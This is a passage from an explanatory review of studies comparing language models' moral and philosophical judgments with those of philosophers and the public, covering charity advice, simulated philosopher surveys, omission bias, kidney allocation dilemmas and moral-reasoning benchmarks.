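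Models seem to go further than philosophers in rejecting meat, but they stop short of philosophers' most common view on race, which is that racial categories should be abolished. A general preference for reform therefore doesn't explain both results. Training to avoid harm might well explain them, since rejecting meat spares animals, while abolishing racial categories could sound dismissive to people who value them. This is a guess from two questions. Finding out whether any pattern holds would require answers from philosophers, the public and campaigners on perhaps 20 or 30 common practices.

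### What models would do with money and careers

Questions about giving are another way to look for reformist views, because they ask for a priority without listing possible answers. The "highly EA-coded" answers about charity and jobs came from a test run on May 9, 2026, by a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. The contributor asked seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, in ten configurations, where they would give money if they had some to give away and which jobs are morally best.

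The contributor scored each reply from 0 to 3. A reply got a 3 if it named effective altruism as the right approach, a 2 if it reasoned that way without using the name, and a 1 if it drew favorably on one of the movement's frameworks or organizations, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell.

| Score | Giving money | Best jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

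Eight of the ten replies about money put global health first. Seven of the replies about jobs ranked work on catastrophic risks from AI first or second. Claude's replies were not clearly closer to effective altruism than ChatGPT's or Gemini's, which counts against the idea that one company deliberately trained its model to answer this way.

Only three of the ten replies mentioned animal welfare as a use for money, each time in second place, and only one mentioned it among the best jobs, in fourth place. One commenter asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral's model how they would distribute a million dollars, and none gave any to animals. DeepSeek later gave the commenter the same result, although a DeepSeek model included two animal funds in its list when another person asked it about charity. Models may therefore reject meat when a survey asks about it but give animals a low priority when nobody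 mentions them.

A preference for efficient charities is also not a reformist opinion in the strict sense, because someone can recommend malaria nets without believing that it is wrong to give to the local museum or spend the money on a holiday. Some effective altruists do believe that, but these two questions didn't cover it. The test shows that models have unusual priorities. Finding out whether they condemn ordinary ones would require a question such as "Is it wrong for a well-paid person to give nothing to the poor?"

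The contributor used private browsing in the San Francisco Bay Area, but commenters noted that Claude can still see a user's saved instructions in that mode. One of them repeated the money question through a service that passes on no such information and got consistent results. Asking in French and Spanish also made little difference in brief trials, although the replies varied a good deal between attempts.

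Who wrote the question mattered more. The contributor's mother, who gives mostly to local and Catholic charities, asked free versions of three chatbots the money question in nearly the same words. Claude's reply scored 2, ChatGPT's 1 and Gemini's 0. These models differ from those in the main test, so the lower scores may be unrelated to the wording.

A commenter offered a simpler explanation for the whole result. People usually have a cause in mind when they ask where to give money, and much of the careful writing for people who don't comes from effective altruists. A model that gave the most common answer in its training text would then sound like an effective altruist, even if its answers did not generally reflect their views. To test this, the commenter wrote to Gemini as a parent whose child had just been to the hospital and who wanted to help families with fewer options. In a couple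 of attempts, the replies contained nothing resembling effective altruism.

Claude's answers to religious questions about charity mostly followed the tradition the user asked about, with effective altruism as one consideration among several. When another commenter asked about the Jewish duty to give to charity, Claude recommended giving most of the money to family and community and reserving a meaningful part for high-impact causes abroad. When asked about voluntary giving in Islam, it named the crises in Gaza and Sudan first, then programs with strong evidence behind them, such as cataract surgery and direct cash transfers. These users hadn't mentioned effective altruism, so its influence extends beyond questions phrased the way its members would phrase them.

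## Models asked to answer as individual philosophers

Language models answering for themselves often agree on questions that divide philosophers, but they might reproduce the division if asked to answer as a different philosopher each time. Silicon sampling, in which a model answers as one real person after another, is based on this idea. *Out of One, Many* (2022) introduced the method, giving GPT-3 short first-person backstories. It argued that a language model contains the biases of many groups, so the right backstory could draw out the attitudes of, for example, Black immigrants or Republican women.

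Survey companies such as Qualtrics have begun experimenting with "synthetic panels" built this way, according to *Tastes without distinction* (2026). The method is especially tempting for surveying experts, who are few and busy. Most of the philosophers invited to the PhilPapers Survey in 2020 didn't complete it. The survey didn't ask whether it is permissible to eat an animal that had lived well, but someone who wanted to know what philosophers think could ask 1,785 simulated ones in an afternoon. The answers would be useful only if the simulated philosophers disagreed in roughly the way real ones do.

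### How Shi and Haupt simulated 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, asked language models to answer as each of 277 philosophers with public profiles on PhilPeople. Each prompt stated where the philosopher worked, where and when they earned their doctorate, and up to five specialties and eight further interests. They then gave the model one of the 100 questions from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey and told it to reply only with its choice.

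Shi and Haupt used GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three small open models. They also used a version of one of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B, that they had trained further on philosophers' answers. They set the temperature to 0, so each model gave its most likely answer for each profile.

They coded answers as 0 for "reject", 0.25 for "lean against", 0.5 for "agnostic", 0.75 for "lean toward" and 1 for "accept". For each question, they calculated the variance of the answers on one option, which is the average squared distance from the mean answer. They then averaged the variances across questions.

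| Source | Share of items answered | Variance per question |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 19% | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.042 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 67% | 0.028 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63% | 0.028 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49% | 0.026 |

The philosophers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulations. Shi and Haupt conclude that models produce an artificial consensus.

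Low variance on this scale can reflect hedging rather than consensus, though. If half of a group accepts a view and half rejects it, the variance is 0.25. If one half only leans toward the view and the other only leans against it, the variance is 0.0625, although the group is just as divided. Some models hedged a lot: 54% of Mistral's answers were "agnostic", and 55% of Qwen's were "lean toward".

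The philosophers' figure is based on 5,281 answers, or about 19 per person. Shi and Haupt say that philosophers selectively answer questions in their areas of expertise. That seems inconsistent with the survey, in which everyone who finished faced at least 50 questions and fewer than 3% skipped the trolley problem. Perhaps many philosophers made only some of their answers public. People are probably more willing to publish a view they hold firmly than one they lean toward, which would raise the human variance.

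Every reply from GPT-5.1 was in a valid format, but about half of its items were blank. The prompt allowed a model to accept one option without addressing the others, so some blanks may be answers endorsing an option that the analysis didn't track. If so, the results could understate disagreement.

Shi and Haupt's project page gives different figures from the paper, 0.071 for philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models. For questions with several answers, the page uses the most popular option, while the paper uses the one with the most variance. On the same data, the paper's rule should give the higher figure for philosophers, but its figure is lower, so something else in the processing must differ. This may be because the page also puts opposite answers, such as "permissible" and "impermissible", on a single scale. Philosophers vary more than the models in both sets of figures, but the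 size of the gap is uncertain.

### Stereotypes and prediction errors

Shi and Haupt also measured how strongly the details in a profile correlated with particular positions. The strongest correlation in any simulation was 0.93, found in GPT-5.1 between specializing in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, on which a person lasts as long as a certain living organism does. The strongest correlation they report for the full survey of 1,785 philosophers is 0.29.

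That contrast is overstated. The strongest correlation among the same 277 philosophers was 0.57. The figure of 0.29 looks too low even for the full survey, because the large share of theists among philosophers of religion implies a correlation of about 0.40 between that specialty and theism.

The human figure of 0.57 may be mostly noise. Shi and Haupt tested about 9,000 links, and with about 53 human answers per question, chance would produce a strongest link of roughly 0.5. GPT-5.1 gave more answers, so the same calculation yields about 0.3 for it, and chance does not explain its 0.93.

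Shi and Haupt measured accuracy by comparing each simulated answer with the real philosopher's and calculating the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. Averaged over the models, the error was 0.19 in the philosophy of science, 0.27 in applied ethics and 0.37 in the philosophy of religion, the highest of 14 fields. The five questions with the largest errors included capital punishment (0.40) and the choice between capitalism and socialism (0.44).

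The averages hide large differences between models. On applied ethics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error of 0.24, GPT-5.1 0.39 and Llama 0.54. Llama's error was higher than it would have been if it had answered "agnostic" every time, since that answer is never off by more than 0.5.

A large error also partly reflects how much the philosophers disagree. Their answers varied most on the arguments for theism, with a variance of 0.17. Someone who predicted the exact average answer for every philosopher on that question would have an error of 0.41 (the square root of 0.17). The models' error was 0.45, so most of it is what anyone would get if they couldn't tell from a profile which philosophers found the arguments convincing.

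### How much should simulated philosophers vary?

A profile leaves out most of what decides a person's view, such as their upbringing, their religion and the arguments they happened to meet. Two philosophers with identical profiles can disagree about the death penalty, but a model at temperature 0 will normally give both the same answer. The law of total variance makes this precise. If Y is a philosopher's answer and X is the profile, then:

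Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The left side is how much philosophers' answers vary overall. The first term on the right is how much the average answer varies between profiles, and the second is how much answers vary among philosophers who share a profile. A predictor that always gave the average answer for each profile would reproduce the first term and none of the second, so its answers would vary less than real philosophers' answers whenever philosophers with the same profile disagree.

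A model that picks from a list gives the most likely answer rather than the average one, which complicates the result slightly. Suppose half of philosophers have profile A and half have profile B, and each philosopher either accepts a view (1) or rejects it (0).

| Share who accept it | Variance among people | Giving the average answer | Giving the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 80%, B 60% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0 |
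| A 80%, B 40% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 within A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 within B, which average 0.20. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, which adds 0.01, for a total of 0.21. The likeliest-answer predictor is right that most people in each group accept the view, but it therefore predicts "accept" for everyone, so its variance is zero.

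In the second row, most As and most Bs are on opposite sides, and the same predictor's answers vary slightly more than people's do. The predictor also exaggerates the link between profile and view, because it puts every A on one side and every B on the other. This gives a correlation of 1, compared with 0.41 among people. A perfectly informed predictor can therefore show both problems that Shi and Haupt describe, too little variety on many questions and overly strong links between profile and view.

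Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much of this applies to the general public. They described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 details about each person, including 21 personal values. The models answered 15 questions for each respondent on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change. The researchers then used regressions to predict the answers from the details, separately for people and for each model. The figures below are scaled so that the variance of people's answers is 1.

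| Part of the variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Both models' answers varied less than people's overall, as we would expect from the law. But a predictor that gave the average answer for each profile would have had a total variance of only about 0.19, and the models' totals were three to four and a half times that. Their answers depended far too strongly on the profile. On whether children should learn obedience above all, the part of the models' variance that the profile predicted was larger than the entire variance among people.

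Shi and Haupt don't estimate how much of the variation in philosophers' answers their profiles predict. If it were also about a fifth, a model that perfectly predicted the average answer for each profile would have a variance of about 0.012 per question. All their models had at least twice that, so the simulated philosophers would vary too much given their profiles, not too little.

Raising the temperature wouldn't restore much of the missing variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o short profiles of Americans and asked it each opinion question 50 times per profile at temperature 1. For 57% of profile-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same. Suchecki and Florès likewise found that repeated runs of GPT-5-mini recovered only 12% of the variation among people that their profiles don't explain.

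Silicon sampling still can't replace a survey, which needs to capture disagreement among people who share a profile. Newer models haven't solved this problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of simulating respondents with GPT-5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from human samples. But the variance argument does make uniform answers weaker evidence that a model represents philosophers as agreeing.

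### Which findings survive

Exaggerated versions of real correlations are weak evidence of stereotyping, because giving every philosopher their most likely answer can turn a moderate difference into a large one. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favor an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the simulations, they were 69 points more likely.

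A correct predictor would not, however, create links that don't exist among people. The best candidate for such a link is the one between specializing in philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity. In the full survey, 19.1% of philosophers held that view, while 43.7% held that a person's survival depends on psychological continuity. Among the 277, philosophers of biology were only about 11 percentage points more likely than others to hold the biological view. If that gap is typical, the psychological view is still the better guess for them. Four of the seven models nevertheless made philosophers of biology more likely than others to hold the biological view, by 43 points on average.

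This comparison rests on little human data, since fewer than five of the 277 philosophers specialize in the philosophy of biology, as Shi and Haupt acknowledge. They add that the full survey reports no such effect, but its published comparisons covered only the one or two specialties that the organizers had matched to each question, and they may not have matched philosophy of biology to the question on personal identity.

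Other results make it more plausible that the link was invented, because the models seem to rely on the detail that sounds most like the question. GPT-5.1 also linked specializing in logic to logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, with a correlation of 0.89. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation was 0.82. In both cases the name of the specialty resembles the name of the view. Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern with far more data. How much someone cared about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's answers, for which country mattered more.

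A well-informed predictor will often be wrong about individual philosophers, but it shouldn't do worse than one that always predicts agnosticism, as Llama did on applied ethics and religion.

Shi and Haupt's claim that the models organize disagreement along too few dimensions fares badly. They used principal component analysis, which looks for sets of positions that tend to go together. The six strongest patterns accounted for 22% of the variance among the 277 philosophers and for 28% to 34% in the simulations. In the full survey, however, the two strongest patterns alone accounted for 12.3% and 8.8%, and four more for at least 2% each. That makes at least 29%, much like the models. (The analysis of the full survey filled in missing answers by estimation, which may have raised its figure.)

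The sample of 277 is too sparse for this purpose. If each philosopher answered a random 19% of the questions, only about ten people would have answered both questions in a typical pair. A correlation calculated from ten people is mostly noise, so even a perfect simulation could not match it closely.

### What further training changed

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama by training it on 3,434 pairs of answers. Each pair contained a position that one of 226 philosophers had reported in the 2009 survey and the opposite position. The training made the reported position more probable relative to its opposite.

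Training more than halved the model's error in the two fields where it had done worst, from 0.54 to 0.25 in applied ethics and from 0.69 to 0.32 in the philosophy of religion. The overall strength of the correlations between its answers also came closer to the philosophers'. But the variance in its answers per question fell by a third, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for all 277 philosophers. Its answers on abortion became clearly less diverse.

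Shi and Haupt suggest several causes, including too little training data. A more important cause may be that the 2009 answers came without details of who gave them, so the model could learn which positions are common among philosophers but not which philosophers hold them. A model that learned only this would make smaller errors and give more uniform answers.

### Simulated physicists and philosophers of science

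*Can Machines Philosophize?* reports a much better match, mainly because it compares group averages. It used an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements concerned scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it is, and its main rival, instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for prediction. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released before the survey was published, answered as each of the 535 respondents.

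The simulated and human means differed by an average of 8.4 points per statement for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano simulated the physicists about as accurately. The simulated physicists were more realist than the simulated philosophers, as in the human data, but by 2.3 points instead of 4.3.

The physicists' result is more impressive because their profiles gave only their field, their experience and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. The philosophers' profiles stated their position in the debate that the questions were about, so the model had been told much of the answer.

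A predictor that gives everyone the average answer for their profile matches the group's average exactly but loses most of the disagreement within the group. The model in Shi and Haupt's study did roughly this. The standard deviation of the answers was 14.7 points smaller for the simulated physicists than for the real ones, and 12.2 points smaller for the philosophers. Human ratings tended to spread across the whole scale or cluster at one end, while the model's clustered around a central value. The model's answers also matched those of individuals only to a limited extent.

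The study infers from overlapping error bars that a judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart. But a judge who saw the full spread of answers could easily distinguish them.

The simulated respondents were also more coherent than the human ones, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers on a scale from 0 to 50. The study remarks, as a provocation, that this might make machines better philosophers than humans. It scores coherence by reversing the answers to instrumentalist statements, so that a high number always favors realism, and then measuring how widely each respondent's answers spread. A narrower spread gives a higher score. But someone who answered 50, the midpoint, to every statement would get a perfect score without holding any view. Some of the model's extra coherence may therefore come from the same caution that narrowed its answers elsewhere.

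### Asking for the split directly

Estimating how philosophers divide on a question may not require simulating individuals. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, and it answered "A" in all 200 runs. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right percentages. Asking for the distribution was also more accurate for real opinions. On 100 questions from Pew's surveys, answers from 100 simulated Americans had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the public's, compared with 0.22 for a single request for the percentages.

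Post-training seems to cause most of the difference. In OLMo-2, a family of open models, the distance between the distribution the researchers requested and the model's answers rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 at the end.

Jang and colleagues didn't test this on philosophers. To do so, researchers could have a model predict what percentage of philosophers in each specialty will give each answer to a set of new questions, then put the questions to a few hundred philosophers and compare their answers with the predictions.

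## Judgments of described moral cases

A described case supplies details that a survey question such as "Is capital punishment permissible?" leaves out. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives models a case in which a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's decision. Respondents all judge the same act, so they are less likely to disagree merely because they pictured different things. They can also explain their judgments, so researchers can compare reasons as well as verdicts.

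But the details in a described case can make it too easy to judge, because the writer has already picked out what is morally important. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that writers of moral cases usually keep only the facts that matter, describe them with loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and end with an explicit choice. Format also matters. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that merely relabeling the options could change models' answers.

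### Everyday dilemmas and the reasons people give

Russo and colleagues' Reddit study, which found the largest gaps between models' and people's verdicts where people were most divided, also compared the reasons behind those verdicts. The researchers started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because models were probably trained on much of the forum, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language, then asked it three times whether the story came from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognized. This makes it less likely that a model just reproduced the forum's verdict from its training data, although the remaining dilemmas may be unusual.

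That left about 32 human judgments per dilemma, and the researchers ran each model the same number of times on each one. Two random samples of 32 from the same evenly split population would differ by about 0.10 on average, so sampling noise accounts for some, but not most, of the 0.34 gap on the most divisive dilemmas.

A classifier identified the values that each explanation appealed to, and the researchers grouped these values under 60 headings. Nine of the ten most common headings were the same for models and people, but models relied on their top ten far more heavily than people did on theirs.

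| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Each group's ten most used values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Autonomy, care and well-being make up 46% of the models' mentions and 12% of people's. This fits the survey results, in which models rated statements about care especially highly. People more often mentioned things like inclusivity, communication and the welfare of children.

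The contrast between 81.6% and 35.2% probably exaggerates how narrow models are compared with an individual person. The human figure pools many people's comments, and each person may also return to a few favorite values. The gap was smaller when Russo and colleagues looked at each dilemma separately. On a scale from 0 (every explanation cites the same value) to 1 (all values are equally common), people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. A fairer test would follow individual commenters across many dilemmas and compare each with a model.

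Models can also give more varied reasons than they do by default. When the researchers gave them sets of values drawn at random from those people cite on the topic, the diversity of the models' values rose by 13.1% and their alignment with people improved by 64.3%.

### Two patients and one kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used much sparser cases in *Who Gets the Kidney?* Two patients need the same kidney, and the respondent knows only each patient's age, how much they drink and how many family members depend on them. Nine of the 14 cases vary one trait at a time, and in the other five respondents must weigh traits against each other. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

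Models mostly agreed with people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they diverged over dependents. Most people favored patients with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favored those with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models also favored patients with more, but this preference only sometimes carried over to cases where age or drinking also differed. A survey item asking whether dependents should count would not have revealed this disagreement, because it is over how much they count relative to other factors.

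People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while individual models departed from their own usual choice in 0.2% to 6.2% of answers. Sixty runs of one model will vary less than answers from many different people, so this difference alone is weak evidence that models are more certain than a typical person.

Dickerson and colleagues therefore added a way to express indecision, such as flipping a coin. People used this option, but models rarely did. This is a better comparison because a single person can choose the coin flip. But someone may choose it because they are quite sure that two patients have equal claims and that a lottery is the only fair way to decide, not because they are undecided.

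The models' decisiveness seems to conflict with how often some assistants avoided a verdict in the conversations that Pradhan and colleagues studied. The format may explain much of the difference, though the models differed too. The kidney prompts required the model to report its choice in a fixed form, while a user talking something through leaves room for a noncommittal answer. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models in the kidney study more likely to express indecision, but they still didn't match people's pattern of uncertainty.

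Models can show some human preferences more strongly than people do and others more weakly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used cases in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another, and measured how strongly each trait affected who was spared. Most models in the GPT-4o family gave more weight than people did to whether someone was obeying the law (0.8 against 0.4) and to saving humans over pets (0.9 against 0.6), but less to saving the young (0.2 against 0.5).

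### Doing harm and letting it happen

People often judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes four experiments on this bias by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. In the first, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, judged 13 realistic moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They were also more altruistic than people on the nine other problems.

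Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Both tendencies persisted with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

The final experiment compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both tendencies strongly, while the base model and Centaur, the psychology-trained version, did not. Because the versions share a base model, this is among the clearer evidence that post-training can change moral judgments, though it comes from only one family of models.

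Lee and colleagues tested for omission bias with 218 pairs of cases. In the second version of the deer case, the friend is about to kill the deer and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second, while someone who thinks it should live will answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times means doing nothing in either version, although the deer lives in one and dies in the other.

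| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones in all three model families where Lee and colleagues could compare them. Gemini often intervened both times, so its low rate of inaction is less reassuring than it looks.

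These rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model play five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only the cases where at least two of the five consistently wanted opposite outcomes. The average rate of double inaction was about 30% on those cases and 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The study also has no human comparison.

A more serious problem is that "no" always means inaction in this test. A model that tends to say "no", as the models in Cheung's experiments did, would therefore appear to have omission bias. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help distinguish this tendency from omission bias, because "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

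It is also debatable whether double inaction is a mistake. Many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone might reasonably believe that they shouldn't order the deer's death but have no duty to prevent it. A preference for "no" is harder to defend, since the wording of a question doesn't affect what one should do.

The preference for inaction conflicts with the results of both LessWrong tests, in which every model chose to switch the trolley. The difference may arise because the trolley problem is famous. Models were trained on many discussions of it and can repeat the usual answer, but less familiar dilemmas have no usual answer.

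### Are models utilitarian?

Utilitarians believe the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, with everyone counting equally. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024 on a psychological scale that splits this outlook into two parts. "Impartial beneficence" means making sacrifices to help others, however distant, and "instrumental harm" means being willing to hurt some people to benefit more people. The models rated general statements, not specific cases, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

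| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, a combination that matches neither ordinary people's views nor any one moral theory. The finding on harm is well supported, but the strong endorsement of beneficence came mainly from small models. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus endorsed it no more than people did. All these models are now old, but their rejection of instrumental harm is consistent with the later survey, in which no model would push a man off a bridge.

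Models' judgments of cases fit a single moral theory less neatly than their answers on the scale do. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 scenarios that earlier studies had used with 1,675 Iranians, most of them Muslim. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some scenarios and deontological answers to others, depending on the details. It may therefore not be useful to ask whether a model is utilitarian, just as it wouldn't be for most people.

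A model's answer can also shift after discussion with copies of itself. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three. After discussion, the models rated directly harming one person to help several as more acceptable, and the odds of a higher rating rose about 1.8-fold. Their ratings of indirect harm, such as harm caused by flipping a switch, did not clearly change. Human groups shift the same way because they become more sensitive to consequences, but the models seemed to shift for other reasons, such as giving less weight to moral rules. Surveys that test models singly could miss how several copies judge when they work together.

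### Models against non-experts and philosophers

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can pick out what matters in a case on their own. In their first experiment, six models and a group of non-philosophers responded to 12 published cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would be useful. Then 590 people compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of these tasks. No model's responses did significantly worse than the human ones on any task, and several models' responses did better.

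The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail, and added responses from professional philosophers. The table uses the study's statistical estimates to show how often each source would do better than the non-philosophers at identifying the relevant features.

| Source | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
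| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | Not included | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues conclude that tests with neatly packaged cases may overestimate models' moral reasoning. That is plausible, but the second experiment also used new human responses, and if these were stronger, every model would have looked worse. In both experiments, the researchers compared each model's first response with the best human response to each case. This favored the humans, so the models' success in the first experiment is more impressive than it appears, and their failure in the second is weaker evidence against them.

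The philosophers did no better than the non-philosophers on any task. This fits the evidence that philosophical training doesn't protect people from order effects, but the design put the philosophers at a disadvantage. For each case, the researchers chose from about five responses by non-philosophers but only three by philosophers. The 586 judges were also members of the public, who may not have noticed or valued what a philosopher does well.

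### Why good advice isn't the same as agreement

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

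Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) note in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training text. They avoided this by using 20 dilemmas published after the release of their model, GPT-4. They also showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that its advice would be similar in style to his. Raters who scored single pieces of advice without knowing the source found the model's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. Raters who saw both chose the model's advice 57% of the time.

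The study also included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, who preferred the model's advice to Appiah's 55.5% of the time. Only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one-third to three-quarters. It doesn't show that experts find the model's advice as good as Appiah's.

Even a precise result would not show that models agree with philosophers. Raters judged how good the advice was, not whether the advisers agreed, and two thoughtful advisers can disagree. Appiah is also only one philosopher, and his view may not be the majority's.

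High public ratings of a model's advice could be a sign of disagreement with philosophers. Suppose a reader asks whether to serve meat at a wedding, and the philosopher's answer is no while the model's is yes. Most people see nothing wrong with meat, so they may well find the model's answer more correct. Post-training on people's ratings also rewards advice that people like, whether or not it is right.

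Style and source affect ratings too. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Americans rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students, but a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style. Meincke and colleagues found that 53.2% of choices favored Appiah's advice when labels showed who had written it, compared with 46.3% when the same advice was unlabeled.

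### The dispute over moral reasoning

Researchers can avoid relying on the public's taste by having experts write down what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a list of criteria for a good response, such as identifying everyone the decision affects. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had a doctorate, helped write the criteria. Another model checks which criteria a response meets. Leading models met about 60–75% of them, which looked like a poor result.

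Zhu and Lazar (2026) dispute that reading in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They point out that the experts wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote free-form analyses, and that a good analysis needn't mention everything relevant. When they asked models to write lists too, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of the experts' criteria, compared with 70.9% for its analyses. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2%.

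Across 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in models' lists and 2,542 found only in experts' lists. Most of the difference came from advice about reasoning well, such as framing the dilemma fairly or admitting uncertainty. The totals were close for points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, at 1,448 for models and 1,330 for experts.

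They also object to the criteria themselves. Experts were supposed to write criteria that most good responses would meet, but GPT-5.4 judged 44% of them too specific. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Broader criteria are easier to meet, so scores were bound to rise somewhat. The rewritten test also barely separates weak models from much stronger ones. Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models are nearly as good as large ones at this kind of analysis, or the new criteria are now easy to meet. Zhu and Lazar's case against the original conclusion is stronger than their case for the models. Nobody had asked philosophers to write free-form analyses under the same conditions, so there was no good reason to call 60–75% low.

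Seth Lazar also coauthored *Discerning What Matters*, and the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, where someone has already selected the facts, and accept that models may do worse in messier situations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble with irrelevant detail, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at listing considerations. These results are compatible, and the newer model may be better at both tasks.

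This dispute is about how well models reason, which is separate from whether they agree with philosophers or the public. A response could meet nearly all of an expert's criteria and still recommend the opposite of what the expert would. To learn whether models agree with philosophers on described cases, researchers would need to give philosophers, the public and models the same unpublished cases and compare their verdicts.
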